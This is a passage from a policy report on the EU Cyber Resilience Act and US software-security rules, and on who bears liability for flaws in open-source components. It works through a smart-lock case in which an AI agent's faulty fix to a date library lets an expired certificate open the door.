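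Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a company can comply without listing the transitive ones. Authorities may collect these lists for whole categories of products and combine them anonymously to see which components the EU depends on. The combined lists could reveal critical components that download counts miss, but they might still omit libraries that products need only indirectly.

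After the sale, the manufacturer normally has to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, including those in components.

#### Important and critical products

Some products need a stricter assessment before sale. "Important" products perform a function that protects other products or could harm many users if it failed. Operating systems, browsers and smart door locks are in class I, and firewalls are in class II. Makers of class I products can do the assessment themselves only if they follow recognised European standards. Class II products need an outside assessment. For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the European Commission can require a security certificate.

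Like the US definition of critical software, these classes depend on function, not popularity, so even a widely used date library doesn't qualify. A product also doesn't become important just because it contains an important component.

#### Dates and delays

The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

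DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, called for the 2027 duties to start only when the supporting standards are available. The Commission restated the 2027 date in July 2026, when it published non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). That month it also proposed extending the 2026 deadlines for drafting the standards by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). Late standards would be a problem for makers of class I products in particular, because they would have to pay for an outside assessment.

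### A flaw in a smart lock

Suppose a company sells a smart door lock in January 2028. The lock uses the Rust version of the leap-year library to reject expired login certificates, and the company has built in version 2.4.1, which contains the agent's faulty fix. A tenant moved out in December, and their certificate expired. On 1 January, the expired certificate opens the door again.

| Party | Position under the Act | Duties |
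|---|---|---|
| Contributor whose agent wrote the fix | Exempt | None |
| Unpaid maintainer who merged it | Exempt | None |
| Foundation supporting the library, if there is one | Steward | Have a security policy, and report exploitation if it helps to develop the library |
| Rust's package registry | Exempt, because it only hosts the library | None |
| Lock company | Manufacturer | Check the library, fix the flaw, tell the maintainer and report exploitation |
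| Shop selling the lock | Distributor in the Act's sense | Check that the lock has its CE marking and documents |

Once the lock company identifies the flaw, it must report it to the maintainer and fix the lock. If it writes its own fix for the library, it must share the code. If it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw without permission, it must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. These duties would be the same if a person had written the faulty lines.

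It is harder to say whether the company broke the law by shipping the lock. The company could show that the library received regular updates and had no known vulnerabilities, and point out that the Act suggests "one or more" of the four steps. An authority could answer that the lock relies on this function to keep people out, so the risk called for further tests. Testing one expired certificate with a date after New Year would have exposed the mistake. The authority seems to have the stronger argument for a lock, but its argument would be much weaker for a digital photo frame using the same function. No regulator or court has had to decide such a case, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

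The householder might also claim compensation. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially, so the householder would claim against the lock company, not the maintainer.

The reporting duty could create a lot of work for the maintainer. If a thousand companies ship the library and find the flaw, each has to report it, since the Act makes no exception for flaws that others have already reported. The maintainer could get a thousand reports and many competing fixes, some of them written by AI agents. But even one good fix from a company would help a volunteer who has no time to write one.

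### Where registries and distributions fall

Under the Act, hosting software on a package registry or code-sharing platform doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially, so PyPI and npm don't have to check the packages that strangers upload. The Act lists hosting among the kinds of support a steward can provide, but a steward has to support specific projects. A foundation that runs a registry is therefore unlikely to be the steward of every package in it.

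Debian gives its software away and relies on volunteers and donations, so it doesn't seem to be a manufacturer. It is also hard to call it a steward, because stewards must be legal persons and a separate non-profit holds Debian's money. Red Hat and SUSE sell their distributions and are manufacturers of operating systems, which are class I products. Their due diligence has to cover thousands of packages. Red Hat also sponsors Fedora, which doesn't make Fedora commercial, but Red Hat may count as its steward.

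A company that sells rebuilt libraries under its own name would probably be a manufacturer too. But if the lock company builds its product on Debian, it can't share its legal duty with Debian's packagers, however carefully they work.

### ENISA's advice on packages

In March 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency published a non-binding advisory for developers who install packages from registries such as npm and PyPI (ENISA, 2026). It doesn't cover distributions' package managers or how maintainers should publish releases.

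The advisory's main example is a web server that needs only ten lines of the developer's own code, but installing Express for it brings in 68 packages in total. ENISA argues that such packages become part of the developer's trusted code and should get "security scrutiny similar to first-party code".

Its detailed recommendations require much less than this. Developers should check a package's provenance, known vulnerabilities, maintainers and recent activity, and inspect any scripts that run during installation. They should then pin the versions they use, keep an SBOM and watch for new warnings. The leap-year library could pass all these checks and still contain the certificate error.

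ENISA also recommends finding out whether a program can reach a vulnerable function. This could spare many product makers urgent work on the certificate error, because most programs that handle dates never check a certificate.

In a short passage on AI-assisted development, ENISA warns that when an agent chooses packages, the developer may not know why it picked one or whether the program needs it. Attackers can also publish malware under package names that AI tools tend to invent, a practice called "slopsquatting". ENISA advises developers to track every package an agent adds, review whether it is necessary, automate the checks on it and strengthen their response to vulnerabilities.

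This is sensible advice for the integrator's own use of AI, but it doesn't address agent-written code inside an established package. A developer could follow all of it and still not know whether anyone had read the code in a given version of that package.

### The United States

The 2021 executive order that led to the US definition of critical software also led to rules for the government's suppliers. From 2022, federal agencies had to obtain a signed statement, or attestation, that a supplier followed certain secure development practices. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, finds these attestations surprisingly weak. The three-page form required only a "good-faith effort" to maintain trusted sources of code. Suppliers who couldn't meet the requirements could submit a plan for doing so, with no deadline. A false attestation could in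 theory bring large penalties, but Choi notes that defence contractors had faced few consequences under a similar scheme.

President Biden tightened the requirements in January 2025, and President Trump removed the stricter parts that June. In January 2026, memorandum M-26-05 from the White House budget office withdrew the general attestation requirement. Each agency now decides what evidence to demand based on its own view of the risk, and may still require an attestation or an SBOM.

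An agency could learn from an SBOM that a product contains version 2.4.1 of the leap-year library, but not that the version was faulty or that an agent had written part of it. The list may also be wrong, and Choi quotes researchers who wrote that "there is as yet no penalty for lying".

Outside government purchasing, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies with unreasonably poor security. Choi cites a count of only 47 such cases by 2024. The agency focuses on businesses, which leaves out most open-source projects. American courts generally enforce software licences that exclude liability, at least when the loss is purely financial. A company that lost money because of the faulty certificate check would therefore often have no claim against the vendor.

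### Should vendors or maintainers be liable?

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body set up by Congress, proposed in 2020 that the "final goods assembler" of software be liable for damage from known flaws it hadn't patched. The vendor chooses the components and earns money from the software, while users can't inspect or repair what they buy. Liability would encourage vendors to fix flaws sooner.

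Choi considers it impractical to put the whole burden on vendors. Choi cites Sonatype figures showing that an average Java application has 148 dependencies, which together change 1,500 times a year. At half an hour per change, checking them would take 750 hours, or 30 weeks for someone who reads code 25 hours a week. Agents could increase the number of changes. Maintainers usually know better than vendors how their code works and fails, so they may be able to prevent some mistakes with less effort. American product law doesn't automatically excuse the maker of a defective component either.

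The usual objections to making maintainers liable are that they are volunteers giving code away, that free code is too valuable to put at risk, and that publishing code is a form of free speech. Open-source licences also say the software comes "as is". Choi answers the first two objections by comparing code with donated food and blood. To encourage these donations, American lawmakers protected donors or blood banks from some kinds of liability, but they didn't excuse every kind of carelessness.

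#### Choi's proposal

Choi would hold maintainers and contributors liable for negligence, but would make negligence harder to prove than in an ordinary case. A court could either apply a professional standard, which compares their conduct with accepted practice among software developers, or require gross negligence, which means conduct that falls below even an obvious minimum.

Under Choi's proposal, "code banks", the services that host open-source code, would have their own duties. These might include verifying contributors' identities, reviewing code, scanning for vulnerabilities and making sure that critical projects have more than one maintainer. Choi argues that a large host can do some of this more cheaply than thousands of separate projects can. The EU, by contrast, exempts hosts. Choi would exempt code shared purely for academic research.

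The professional standard could work badly for agent-written code. If most maintainers merge agents' changes without reading them, a maintainer who did the same could argue that this was accepted practice. Choi's history of blood banks illustrates the danger. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma was available in the late 1960s but didn't come into common use until the early 1980s. Some courts later refused to accept the industry's customs as a complete defence. A gross negligence rule would avoid part of this problem, because a court could find it reckless to let an agent merge and publish unread login code, even if many projects did so.

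The comparison with blood is also weaker for subtle errors, because a blood bank can test every donation for a known virus, but no standard test finds every mistake in a program's logic. Choi acknowledges that software has no effective safety codes like those for food.

#### What open-source advocates fear

Advocates of open source worry that volunteers would stop publishing if they could be sued. One maintainer deleted a popular package from PyPI over compulsory two-factor login, and a lawsuit would be far worse. Choi accepts that many contributors have too little money to pay damages, but thinks the risk of being sued would discourage careless amateurs and make dedicated maintainers more professional. It could equally drive away careful volunteers, who are more likely to read the rules and worry about them. The companies using their code would then have fewer people to fix it.

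Hansteen (2026) argues in *What has (can) the EU Cyber Resilience Act done (do) for you?* that the Act is far from the end of open source that some people feared. But the Act exempts unpaid maintainers, so its acceptance wouldn't show that they would tolerate liability under Choi's proposal.

### Who pays for checking

The Act makes manufacturers pay for their own due diligence but doesn't require them to fund the projects they rely on. It allows the Commission to create voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which manufacturers, users or governments could finance. One assessment could then serve many companies, though each would still have a reason to let the others pay for it.

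Public money pays for maintenance, tools and compliance help. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund committed more than €23 million to about 60 open-source projects in its first two years. According to *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare for the EU* (Loungou, 2026), the EU also funds OCCTET, which offers smaller companies free tools for identifying components, dealing with vulnerabilities and preparing the Act's paperwork.

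The US government nearly paid for tools to automatically check every package uploaded to PyPI, a software registry. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI and had an annual budget of about $5 million, applied for a two-year, $1.5 million grant to develop them. It withdrew in October 2025 because the grant's conditions would have restricted its diversity programmes.

Technology companies pay for open-source security through foundations as well as their own security teams. In March 2026, a group including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation, partly to help maintainers cope with AI-generated vulnerability reports.

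These sums are small compared with the cost of having people read releases. If a reviewer costs $150,000 a year, the thirty reviewers needed for the invented list of 500 components would cost $4.5 million a year. The companies' $12.5 million would pay them for less than three years, with nothing left to fix what they found. Reviewing the list of 3,500 components would cost $31.5 million a year.
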